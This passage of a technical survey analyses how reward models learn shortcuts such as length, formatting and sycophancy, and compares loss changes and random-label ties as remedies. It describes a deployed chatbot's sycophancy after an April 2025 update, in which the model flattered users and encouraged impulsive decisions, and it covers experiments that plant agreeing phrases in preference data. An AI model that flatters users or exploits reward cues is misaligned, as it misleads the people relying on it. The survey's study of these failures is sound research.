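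General-purpose language models did much worse in the same test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, preferred the sycophantic version 75–85% of the time, which goes well beyond human preferences. The maximum-margin calculation doesn't apply to these judges, because they compare two answers directly in text and were not fitted to the Skywork pairs with a linear output layer. They matter here mainly because AI judges label many preference datasets, and their bias would then be in the labels.

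Selecting answers by score gives mixed results too. Papadatos and Freedman asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, with the user saying either "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". When they used UltraRM's scores to select the feedback, it followed the user's opinion more as the number of candidate answers increased, up to 32. Sharma and colleagues found that selecting answers this way with the Claude 2 reward model made them less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. A reward model can favour one kind of sycophancy and penalize another, which is hard to explain with a single weight on agreement.

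### Phrases planted in the training pairs

Planting a phrase in the data removes the doubt about what the labels reward, because the experimenter sets the rate. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, added "Yes, you are right." to the start of answers in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. They varied the share of pairs that had the phrase and how often it went to the chosen answer instead of the rejected one. They then trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected answer. The standard Bradley–Terry model had these accuracies:

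| Phrase in chosen answer | 20% of pairs altered | 40% altered | 80% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 91.0% | 88.9% | 90.7% |
| 50% | 84.9% | 84.8% | 85.3% |
| 70% | 83.1% | 82.6% | 79.7% |

The middle row can serve as the baseline because the phrase predicts nothing there, though the comparison includes no model trained on clean data. With 80% of pairs altered, accuracy fell by 5.6 points when the phrase favoured the chosen answer and rose by 5.4 when it favoured the rejected one, which is the near-symmetry a predictive cue should produce.

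At the population optimum, a phrase that appears in the chosen answer in 70% of the pairs containing it adds log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the score, however many such pairs there are. The bottom row doesn't quite fit this, because the drop from the baseline grows from 1.8 to 5.6 points as more pairs contain the phrase. Unfinished training could explain the growth, since the model has had more steps to learn a common phrase. A margin effect could also explain it, since pairs without the phrase also limit its weight in the maximum-margin solution. But the top row has no such trend, and the differences are small enough that they may be due to chance.

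Li and colleagues compared the standard model with their own method, DIR. It adds a small classifier that tries to tell, from the difference between two hidden states, which answer has the cue. The classifier trains to get better at this. The reward model trains on the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty:

average of log q(own cue label | H) − average of log q(random cue label | H).

Here H is the difference between the hidden states and q is the classifier's probability. The penalty estimates an upper bound on the mutual information between the hidden states and the cue, which measures how much one reveals about the other. It is large when the classifier gives a pair's own label a much higher probability than a label drawn from the batch, so the reward model lowers it by removing the cue from its features. In the hardest condition (80% altered, 70% in the chosen answer), DIR scored 86.2%,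 compared with 79.7% for the standard model. It also scored slightly higher on unaltered test pairs, with 87.2% compared with 86.4%.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted a much stronger cue. They first trained the underlying language model to open 80% of its messages with "Sure, here is the response:". They then added the phrase to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected answers in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. In the test pairs, 30% of chosen and 30% of rejected answers had the phrase, so it didn't indicate which answer was chosen.

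| Reward model | Clean training and test | Planted phrase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% | −11.4 |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | −1.7 |

If the phrase was added to each answer independently, the training data had 16 pairs with the phrase only in the chosen answer for every pair with it only in the rejected answer. At the population optimum, the phrase would add log 16, or about 2.8, to an answer's reward, which is enough to outweigh most differences in quality. The standard model's failure can therefore be explained without a margin effect.

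The drop is larger than reliance on the phrase alone would explain. Only one of the two answers has the phrase in 42% of test pairs. A model that always followed it would get half of those right, and if it kept its 70.6% accuracy on the rest, it would score 62% overall. The standard model scored 59.2%, so it must also have become worse at judging quality. This could be because the phrase alone ranked most training pairs correctly, leaving little gradient for learning anything else. The altered starting model may also have contributed.

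CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, splits the hidden state into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. A second output layer is trained to predict the preference from the other part, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. A reconstruction loss makes the two parts together preserve the hidden state's information, and a penalty limits how much information the scored part can hold. Unlike DIR, CausalRM needs no labels for the cue.

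It isn't obvious why this should remove a planted phrase. The phrase predicts the preference very well, so the adversarial layer would push it out of the unscored part rather than into it. The limit on information may explain much of the improvement, since InfoRM uses only such a limit and still cuts the drop from 11.4 points to 4.0.

Yang and colleagues also tested for length bias, using reward models trained on mathematics problems. They grouped the chosen test solutions by length and calculated the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. It was only 0.03 for CausalRM and far higher for the standard model and the other baselines, which mostly gave longer solutions lower scores. But this test compares solutions to different problems, and longer solutions tend to belong to harder ones, so the padding test of Fein and colleagues would be a better check.

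Neither phrase fully counts as agreement, because "Sure, here is the response:" doesn't endorse anything, and Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." whether or not the user was right. A reward model can detect both phrases from the answer alone, so they behave like formatting cues with a large B and a single direction. The experiments show that reward models readily learn a planted phrase, but a model could ignore such phrases and still favour answers that side with the user in different words.

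### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed chatbot followed a change in the rewards used to train it. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, including those involving memory and newer data, had each looked beneficial separately but had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

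A weighted sum of rewards can switch from penalizing flattery to rewarding it when only the weights change. If the primary signal lowers the score of a flattering answer by 1 and user feedback raises it by 2, the sum rewards flattery once feedback has more than half the weight of the primary signal. OpenAI's tests didn't detect the problem. Its release checks included no sycophancy evaluation, and the users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

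This was mostly a problem with the labels and how much weight they got. People rated replies to their own messages, which Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most bias. OpenAI doesn't describe how it turned the ratings into a reward, so the episode offers no evidence about margins.

### Training length and the size of the cue

A margin effect should change when the developer repeats the training pairs or increases the cue's size in the features. Li and colleagues varied how common and how predictive their phrase was, but not its size or the length of training. Yang and colleagues used a single setting for the phrase.

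Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked sycophancy over the course of training, but in a language model, not a reward model. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with AI judges instructed either to emphasize or to suppress a value such as supportiveness, using 20 values chosen because they were likely to favour sycophancy. The gap in inappropriate agreement between the emphasized and suppressed versions grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. The judges' instructions stayed the same throughout, so the growth reflects the language model adapting to a fixed reward, not a reward model drifting towards its maximum-margin solution.

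A direct test would apply the earlier comparison of repeated and fresh pairs to prompts in which users state opinions on both sides of many questions. Each pair would contain two answers of equal quality, one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. If the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time, the population optimum gives it a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. It would suggest a margin effect if the lead rose well above 0.41 only with repeated pairs, and by a larger factor than the score gap for quality. Running the test with a planted phrase as well would help to interpret a negative result. If the lead grew for the phrase but not for agreement, the representation of agreement in the hidden state would probably be too small or too scattered.

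## Changing the loss

Training drifts towards the maximum-margin solution because of the shape of the logistic loss, so a different loss might remove a shortcut that the drift causes. However, many popular changes to the loss do not change the maximum-margin solution. Some of them still improve reward models, which is some evidence about how close real training gets to that solution.

### Fixed weights and offsets

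The simplest change is to multiply each pair's loss by a fixed weight, for example to make opposing pairs count for more. At large margins the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), and

c × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log c)).

Multiplying a pair's loss by c has the same effect as subtracting log c from its margin, so a multiplier of 10 subtracts about 2.3. On separable pairs the margins grow without limit, so this fixed subtraction matters less and less, and the model's weights tend to the same direction as they would without the multiplier.

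Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved this for any pair weights between 1/M and M. Up to a constant factor, the distance from the maximum-margin direction after t steps is at most

(log n + D + M) / (γ log t),

where n is the number of pairs and γ is the largest achievable minimum margin. D measures how much the chosen pair weights differ from the proportions in which the support vectors make up the maximum-margin solution. Pair weights change only the numerator. Weights that favour pairs with small margins make D smaller, so they can bring the model to the maximum-margin solution sooner. That helps only if this solution relies less on the cue than a briefly trained model does.

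In the worked example, with eight opposing pairs and private features of size 6, length supplies half of an aligned pair's margin in the limit, or about ½ log t. Giving the opposing pairs ten times the weight lowers length's contribution by 0.51 and raises quality's by the same amount, and neither change grows with further training. Ignoring other constants, length's share is then 43% instead of 50% after 1,000 steps, and 46% after a million.

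A fixed offset does much the same. The reward model for Llama 2, Meta's open language model from 2023, used the loss −log σ(m − δ), where the offset δ is larger when labellers found the chosen answer clearly better. At large margins, the offset acts as a weight of e^δ, so an offset of 3 makes a pair count about 20 times as much. At a margin of zero, it less than doubles the pair's gradient. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this loss and another that weights each pair by the labelled difference. Neither loss can change the limit on separable pairs.

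Pair weights do matter when labels conflict. In the earlier example of ties, the longer answer won three times and the shorter one once, which gave length a finite weight of log 3. Tripling the weight of the one pair that the shorter answer won brings length's weight to zero. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that pair weights determine the finite part of the solution, which comes from the conflicting pairs, but do not affect the direction in which the solution grows.

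The weights would also matter with a loss that falls more slowly. If the loss were 1/m for large margins, a weight of 4 would have the same effect as dividing the margin by 4, and that factor would remain however large the margins grew. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that for losses with polynomial tails, the limiting direction depends on the weights. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) puts the boundary in roughly the same place. Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of m, but not for losses with heavier tails.

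### Weight decay

Weight decay adds λ‖w‖² to the loss, so training on separable pairs has a finite solution for any λ above zero. As λ shrinks toward zero, this solution grows and its direction approaches the maximum-margin direction. This again follows from the exponential tail, because when the weights are large, the pairs with the smallest margins account for nearly all the loss.

Very strong decay keeps every margin near zero, so all pairs influence the weights equally. The weights then point along the sum of the difference vectors, as they do after the first training step. In the earlier example with 68 aligned and 32 opposing pairs, length's share rises from 21% with very weak decay to 76% with very strong decay, so more weight decay can make a length bias worse. Puli and colleagues found that the shortcut persisted under this kind of decay in their linear experiment.

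Weight decay on the output layer may have little growth to counteract anyway. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the output weights of four reward models and found that their norm was about 1 both before and after training. During that single pass through the data, the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers moved steadily further apart. So margins in a fully fine-tuned reward model seem to grow mostly because the features change.

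### Losses with a finite target

A loss can instead have its minimum at a finite margin, so that training reduces any larger margin. If the model can fit every pair, all the margins end up equal.

Puli and colleagues give the theoretical case for a uniform margin. Their Theorem 2 uses the same data as their result on maximum-margin solutions, with a shortcut, a stable feature that always matches the label, and random noise. Suppose there are fewer features than examples, and a linear classifier gives every training example the same margin b. With probability 1, its weight on the stable feature is b and all its other weights are zero. The n equations w · dᵢ = b have this solution, and with n larger than the number of features they have no other. (At least one example has to oppose the shortcut. Otherwise the shortcut and the stable feature are indistinguishable, though in a sample of 1,000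 with a 90% shortcut this essentially never happens.)

Two aligned pairs show the difference. Their difference vectors are (1, 1) and (1, 3), so they have the same quality gap but different length gaps. The maximum-margin solution is (½, ½), which gives margins of 1 and 2. With weight a on quality and b on length, equal margins require a + b = a + 3b, so b = 0 and length gets no weight.

This depends on the quality gaps being equal. If the second pair has twice the quality gap, its vector is (2, 3), and the only solution with both margins at 1 is a weight of 2 on quality and −1 on length. The model now penalizes length only to offset the larger quality gap. Puli and colleagues designed their theory for perception tasks, such as recognizing hair colour, where a single feature determines the label. Answers to a prompt can differ slightly or greatly in quality, and a uniform margin does not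 reflect the size of that difference.

The theorem also requires more examples than features. In the worked example with one opposing pair and a private feature of size 6, the maximum-margin solution already has a margin of exactly 1 on every pair, and length contributes 82% of that margin on the aligned pairs. Gradient descent from zero on a loss that aims for equal margins reaches the same direction. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that uniform-margin solutions are not unique in models with more parameters than examples, so the loss alone does not determine which one training reaches. This is a serious gap in the argument for a reward model with billions of parameters.

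### Four margin-control losses

Puli and colleagues propose four losses that favour uniform margins. Writing ℓ(m) for the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), they are:

| Loss | Formula | Margin at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| σ-damp | ℓ(m × σ(−m/T)) | 1.28T |
| σ-stitch | ℓ(m) up to m = u, then ℓ(2u − m) | u |
| Log penalty | ℓ(m) + λ log(1 + m²) | 2.65 for λ = 0.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | ℓ(m) + λm² | 1.18 for λ = 0.1 |

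For σ-damp, Puli and colleagues give the target margin as 0.278T, the largest value the damped margin can take. It occurs when the margin itself is 1.28T. Spectral decoupling is older than their paper, and Lim and colleagues used this penalty to test whether shortcuts survive without large margins. In a reward model, the margin m would be the score gap between the two answers.

On their linear task, σ-damp reached nearly perfect test accuracy, while the ordinary loss stayed below 40%. They then fine-tuned neural networks on two image datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds, and on CivilComments, the dataset of toxic and harmless comments. The table shows accuracy on the worst group. The first figure in each cell is for settings chosen using validation data with the cue labelled, and the second is for settings chosen without those labels.

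| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Log penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Every margin-control loss beat the ordinary loss in every column. In nearly every comparison, these losses also matched or beat Just Train Twice, which first trains a model to find the examples the shortcut gets wrong and then gives those examples extra weight. The pattern is consistent, although each figure averages only two runs and the first CelebA figure for the ordinary loss has a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

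The pattern's implications for margins are less clear, since these networks had more parameters than examples and Theorem 2 doesn't cover them. The ordinary loss was also very sensitive to the learning rate and weight decay, which changed its worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. The best ordinary model came from the thirteenth pass of a run with large values of both. At that point the loss was about 0.4 on both aligned and opposing examples, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.7. Puli and colleagues argue that large learning rates and strong decay imitate margin control by keeping margins small and even. The same observation would also fit Barsbey and colleagues' explanation that a large learning rate makes the misclassified exceptions dominate the loss.

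### Label smoothing and IPO

Label smoothing, which many reward-model developers already use, also sets a finite target. At rate e it treats each label as correct with probability 1 − e, so the loss is

−(1 − e) log σ(m) − e log σ(−m).

Since log σ(−m) = log σ(m) − m, this equals −log σ(m) + em, which is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty proportional to the margin. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, derive this form. The slope is e − σ(−m), which is zero when

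m = log((1 − e)/e).

The target is log 9, or 2.20, at e = 0.1 and 4.60 at e = 0.01. The average training loss at e = 0.1 can't fall below 0.325, so a loss close to this means the model has fitted nearly every pair.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO from Azar and colleagues, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

(h − 1/(2τ))².

Here h is DPO's margin divided by β. The constant τ controls how closely the model stays to the reference, and at τ = 0.1 the target for h is 5. If 75% of labellers would prefer the chosen answer, then with unlimited data h would reach half the target, because the conflicting labels partly cancel.

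*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) cites Azar and colleagues' criticism that Bradley–Terry training drives predicted preferences towards certainty. The paper's reward model reads N example comparisons along with the prompt and estimates a confidence as well as a score. A penalty of strength λ/N pulls its predictions towards uncertainty. With a uniform prior, as in the paper, the best margin is log(1 + N/λ), which at λ = 1 is 0.69 for one example and 2.83 for sixteen. The theorem that gives this margin treats the outputs for each pair as free variables, so it doesn't determine how much of the margin comes from length.

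*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends the hinge loss, max(0, target − m), to make score differences meaningful. This loss is zero for every pair past the target, so it sets a minimum margin but no maximum. With very weak weight decay, its solution is the support vector machine, which is again the maximum-margin solution.

None of these targets removes a cue that predicts the label, and some make it relatively stronger. For a linear model, IPO's squared loss is equivalent to the least-squares fit in the earlier analysis of predictive cues. In that analysis, the cue made up 36% of an average aligned margin, compared with 22% under the logistic loss. Label smoothing shrinks large score gaps more than small ones. Suppose a response with a list wins 65.5% of the time and one with some serious error loses 99% of the time. With unlimited data, the ordinary loss gives score gaps of 0.64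 for the list and 4.60 for the error. Smoothing at 0.1 reduces these to 0.51 and 2.11, which raises the list's gap from 14% to 24% of the error's.

### Penalties on the scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues restrain the scores more directly. Their batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization adds

λ × (average score of all answers in the batch)²

to the Bradley–Terry loss. They argue that it stops extreme scores, but it puts no limit on margins. If every chosen answer scores 100 and every rejected one −100, the average is zero and so is the penalty. Hong and colleagues give the penalty's gradient as proportional to each answer's own score. That would be right for a penalty on the sum of squared scores, whereas the square of an average has the same gradient for every answer in the batch.

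The penalty does act on what two answers to the same prompt have in common, which the Bradley–Terry loss ignores. If a batch contains many prompts with two long answers, and length raises both scores, the average score rises and the penalty pushes the weight on length down. This may partly explain their most interesting result. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the Skywork pairs, with and without the penalty, and used each to train a language model. The language model trained using the penalized reward model gave answers that were 40% shorter, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbot answers, was 7% higher. The penalty also raised accuracy on RM-Bench by more than 5%.

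Other versions of the idea have had less success. TRL, a widely used training library, has an option that penalizes a non-zero average score. *BaseReward* (2025), a reward model for images and text, tested a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which is also zero when the scores are equal and opposite. It tried strengths up to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its default recipe.

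*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a penalty that bounds the scores. Its reward model learns from graded ratings instead of binary labels, using thresholds to separate the grades. Without a penalty, scores for both chosen and rejected answers diverged during training. Penalizing the thresholds kept the scores stable, because the two share a scale.

### Preserving features and softening labels

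Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged and restrict the features. They keep the language model's original output layer alongside the new scoring layer and train both on the same hidden states, so the model must remain able to generate the chosen answers. The total loss is (1 − α) times the Bradley–Terry loss plus α times a text-generation loss.

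With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 training pairs, this raised accuracy from 68.8% to 71.5% on test pairs from the training source and from 70.3% to 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Label smoothing lowered both figures slightly. In the GRAM experiments, the same method raised the average score on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs, from 74.1% to 77.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 72.8% to 71.2% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

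Under the theory, this method changes the sizes of the cue and the private features, but not the solution that training approaches for given features. If the original language model represents length strongly, preserving its features would also keep B large.

Iterative data smoothing, from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, changes the labels during training. After each pass it replaces the label y, which starts at 1, with

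(1 − β) y + β σ(m),

a mixture of the old label and the model's own prediction. It targets a problem that arises when some comparisons are rare. In their example, labellers compare answers 1 and 2 a thousand times but answers 1 and 3 only once. Answer 1 is better than both, yet there is a 27% chance that the single comparison goes to answer 3. The ordinary loss then sends the score of answer 3 towards infinity. With smoothing, the rare comparison has hardly moved the scores by the time its label has faded to ½.

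If training runs long enough, this happens to every comparison. Zhu and colleagues prove that the only fixed point of the process is a score gap of zero and a label of ½. The method works because frequent comparisons reach roughly the right gap long before their labels fade toward ½, so training has to stop before they do.

The model learns a shared cue from thousands of pairs, so the cue behaves like a frequent comparison, while a private feature behaves like a rare one. The method should therefore prevent memorization but keep the cue. It could even reverse the preference in opposing pairs. Zhu and colleagues used β = 0.7 in their experiments with language models. If the model initially misranks an opposing pair with a margin of −2, the new label is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12, or 0.38, and from then on the model learns from that pair to prefer the longer, worse answer.

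They tested the method on HH-RLHF prompts and answers, with labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the test loss with smoothed labels kept falling. This is good evidence that the method reduces overfitting, but they didn't measure any cue, such as length, formatting or sycophancy.

### When the distance between answers sets the pace

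Xie and colleagues start from the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss. For the output layer, a pair's gradient has size

σ(−m) × ‖dᵢ‖.

The first factor is the model's error on the pair. The second is the distance between the hidden states of the two answers, which does not depend on whether the model ranks them correctly. For the rest of the network, the gradient has an upper bound of the same form. Two solutions to a mathematics problem that differ in one wrong step have similar hidden states, so they produce a small update even when the model ranks them incorrectly. The hidden states of a refusal and a harmful answer are far apart, so that pair produces a large update.

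The measurements agree with this. Among pairs with nearly the same error, gradients grew with distance. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

average distance / ‖dᵢ‖,

where the average is a running one over recent batches. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B reward models on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets, and report average accuracy on RewardBench.

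| Loss | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 72.25 | 75.24 |
| With margin offset | 71.23 | 74.15 |
| With labelled difference as weight | 72.53 | 74.84 |
| Label smoothing | 69.95 | 74.39 |
| Sum-to-zero penalty | 72.23 | – |
| Gradient clipping | 72.69 | – |
| NormBT | 73.57 | 76.96 |

On the Skywork pairs, NormBT raised the average from 78.63 to 80.12 for Gemma and from 80.31 to 81.48 for Llama. Most of the improvement came from reasoning, where the first Gemma model went from 75.4 to 80.7. The sum-to-zero penalty made no difference here, although Hong and colleagues found that it improved results with a larger model and other data.

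With frozen features, NormBT amounts to a set of fixed pair weights, because each pair's distance never changes and the running average affects all pairs equally. On separable pairs, it would therefore lead to the same direction as the plain loss. If such a reweighting helps, training probably stopped well before its limit. Alternatively, some pairs may conflict, in which case the weights matter however long training lasts, or, in a fine-tuned model, the weights may influence which features the network learns. None of these explanations applies to a reward model that has reached its maximum-margin solution. The same reasoning applies to the pair weights that Wang and colleagues estimated to make a reward model less dependent on style.

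Whether NormBT reduces a length bias depends on the data. Suppose half the pairs have the difference vector (1, 0) and half have (1, 3), where the second coordinate is length. After one training step, length supplies 82% of an aligned pair's margin with the plain loss and 68% with NormBT. NormBT lowers the share because it gives more weight to the equal-length pairs, whose answers are closer together. Now suppose there are 68 aligned pairs and 32 opposing pairs, and each opposing pair also has a private feature of size 6. NormBT then raises the share from 76% to 85%, because the private features push the opposing pairs' answers further apart and NormBT gives those pairs less weight.

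Xie and colleagues also tested one pair of models on RM-Bench. With NormBT, accuracy on the Hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, rose from 29.5% to 32.5%, and accuracy on the Easy pairs fell from 84.6% to 83.8%. When style is separated from correctness as before, the effect of style fell from 0.78 to 0.72 standard deviations, and the effect of correctness rose from 0.24 to 0.27. The model still depended heavily on style, though slightly less than before.

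### Why smoothing helped in one study and hurt in another

Label smoothing lowered the score of Xie and colleagues' Gemma model by 2.3 points, but in GRAM it raised a 3-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 82.1% to 83.6%. An 8-billion-parameter version did best at a smoothing rate of 0.1, scoring 85.1%, and got worse at higher rates.

GRAM reads both answers together and predicts the letter A or B. This matters for the theory because GRAM therefore has no separate score for each answer and no difference vector of the usual kind. It also trains first on unlabelled pairs of answers by learning to write them. The improvement depended on the form of smoothing, since a more standard one reached only 82.5%.

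Xie and colleagues attribute the 3-point drop in reasoning accuracy in their own experiments to weaker updates. At a margin of zero, smoothing at 0.1 reduces a pair's gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.4, and pairs with similar answers had small gradients to begin with. When they combined smoothing with NormBT, the Gemma model scored 73.46, almost as much as with NormBT alone. Smoothing therefore seems to have slowed the learning of fine distinctions in a short run, which doesn't show that it changes the limit of a long one.

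### Choosing a loss

Most of these studies can't show which loss reduces shortcuts in reward models, because they measured overall performance, such as accuracy, test loss or the quality of the answers a reward model selects, rather than reliance on a cue. That is true of Yang and colleagues' work on hidden states, iterative data smoothing, GRAM, *BaseReward* and nearly all of the NormBT experiments. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that a length feature can distort the size of scores without changing the ranking of benchmark pairs, so accuracy may not reveal the distortion. Puli and colleagues did measure reliance on a cue, but in classifiers. Hong and colleagues measured the length of a language model's answers, which depends only indirectly on the reward model.

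Two studies change the loss used to train reward models. Ye and colleagues use an objective that makes the reward insensitive to chosen groups of changes, and they report that language models trained with the resulting reward models depend less on shortcuts. *reWordBench* (2025) adds a penalty when a text and its paraphrase receive different scores. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, this roughly halved the drop in accuracy when the input was transformed, and it also helped with kinds of transformation not used in training. If a paraphrase changes the length, the penalty would act directly on the reward model's reliance on length, whichever mechanism had produced it.

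A developer who trains for one pass should first check the margins. If few pairs have margins above 2.2, label smoothing at 0.1 is not acting as a target and mostly slows training. Pair weights can still have a large effect at that stage, so NormBT or extra weight on opposing pairs is a more sensible first experiment.

Over many passes on separable pairs, fixed weights and offsets gradually lose their effect, so a loss with a finite target becomes more promising. It can change the direction of the solution only if the ordinary loss leaves the training margins unequal. In the worked example they are already nearly equal, so it has little to correct. This loss is riskier when quality gaps vary widely across pairs, because equal margins can then turn a preference for length into a penalty on it.

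If the cue predicts the labels, the reward model's reliance on it isn't caused by the limit of training, and neither a target nor a general penalty on scores will remove that reliance. Either the loss has to include a term specific to the cue, as in Li and colleagues' DIR, or the training pairs have to change.

Smoothing, IPO and weight decay all shrink the reward model's scores. A smaller score gap between padded and unpadded responses is therefore a sign of less reliance on length only if the gap between responses with a known difference in quality has shrunk by less.

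## Changing the training pairs or correcting the score

A developer can reduce a reward model's reliance on a cue that predicts the labels by changing the training pairs so that the cue predicts them less well, or by removing the cue's contribution from the score after training. The simplest change to the data is to add pairs with uninformative labels.

### Ties with random labels

A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in a cue. In an example from *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, two hotel reviews praise the same service and location, but one adds a list of amenities. The developer randomly marks one answer as chosen and mixes the pair in with the ordinary ones, without changing the loss function.

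Let b be the weight on length and B the difference in length between the two answers. The margin is Bb if the coin favours the longer answer and −Bb if it favours the shorter one, so the average loss is

½ log(1 + e^(−Bb)) + ½ log(1 + e^(Bb)).

This is smallest at b = 0, and its slope is (B/2) tanh(Bb/2). Ties therefore have no effect on a model that ignores length, and they push the weight on length toward zero more strongly as that weight grows. They don't directly affect the weight on quality, because the two answers are equally good. The labels have to be random, because if the longer answer won more than half of the ties, the model would learn to prefer length.

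Suppose a share α of the training set is ordinary pairs and the rest is ties. Let C be the average squared cue difference in the ordinary pairs and Cₜ the same figure for the ties. When margins are small and all the cues vary equally and independently, the theory gives

cue weight with ties ÷ cue weight without ties ≤ αC / (αC + (1 − α)Cₜ).

If 30% of the pairs are ties and their cue differences are the same as in the ordinary pairs, the cue keeps at most 70% of its weight. If the squared differences in the ties are five times as large, it keeps at most 32%, or at most 64% with only 10% ties. A few ties with large cue differences can therefore reduce the weight more than many ties with small ones. The proof also assumes that adding ties doesn't increase the ordinary pairs' net pull on the cue. In simulations, linear models trained on 8,000 pairs closely matched the formula.

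In the earlier worked example, a cue favoured the chosen answer in 90% of pairs, and the small-margin calculation attributed 36% of an average aligned margin to the cue. If ties with the same cue difference make up 30% of the training set, the cue's share falls to 20%. The weight on quality rises from 1.18 to 1.38, closer to the 1.6 it would have without the cue, because the cue now accounts for less of the preference that quality could explain. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* reports the same effect in simulations, where adding ties removed about 80% of the gap between the learned quality weights and those of a model trained without the cues.

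### The hotel experiment

The main test with a language model uses artificial hotel descriptions. The model has to recommend the better of two hotels, as determined by price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities. Building age, chain tier, lobby size, number of employees and three other details make no difference to quality, but in the training data the better hotel almost always has the more attractive values for these details.

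The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B with DPO for one pass over 5,000 ordinary pairs, with and without ties. For each tie, they paired two hotels of nearly equal quality, gave one the best values on all seven cues and the other the worst, and labelled the pair at random. When included, ties made up 30% of the training set.

| Training data | Cues as in training | Cues unrelated to quality | Cues reversed |
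|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With strong-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With ties whose cues follow quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

Ties raised accuracy under reversed cues by more than 22 points without lowering it on ordinary test pairs. In the last row, the slightly better hotel in each tie also had the slightly more attractive cues. These weaker ties raised accuracy by less than 13 points, which fits the formula's emphasis on contrast.

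A model that ignored the cues would score the same on all three tests. The tie-trained model's scores span almost ten points, so it probably still relies on the cues somewhat. However, a leftover preference for attractive cues should have made the reversed test the hardest, and it wasn't.

In a separate sweep over five random seeds, reversed-cue accuracy rose from 64.1% to 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the training set. It reached 86.4% at 50% ties, so the first ties helped most. A small neural network trained on artificial data improved from about 25% to 70% when a quarter of its pairs were ties, which suggests that the method doesn't require a separate feature for each cue.

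### Choosing which ties to add

Ties add training time, and some barely change the model, because the slope of a tie's loss is zero when the model already scores both answers equally. In October 2026, Moya and colleagues built on this with a method for choosing the most useful ties from a larger pool.

They first train a model on the ordinary pairs alone. They then measure its reliance on cues by the average squared contribution of the cues to the margin, and calculate how much each candidate tie would reduce that quantity. The exact calculation requires the curvature of the loss, which is expensive to estimate for a language model. A cheaper rule only needs the score gap m that the trained model gives the two answers. If the cue differences in the ties are normally distributed and vary in the same way as in the ordinary data, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to

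m × tanh(m/2).

A tie with a gap of 2 is then worth about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5. The developer can pick the ties with the largest gaps in either direction and retrain from the original starting point.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a new version of the hotel task and on pairs of safe and unsafe answers with emojis inserted. In the emoji task, the safe answer is always the better one and usually has more emojis in training. They made each tie by pairing a safe answer with a copy that had its emojis removed. Each task had 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties.

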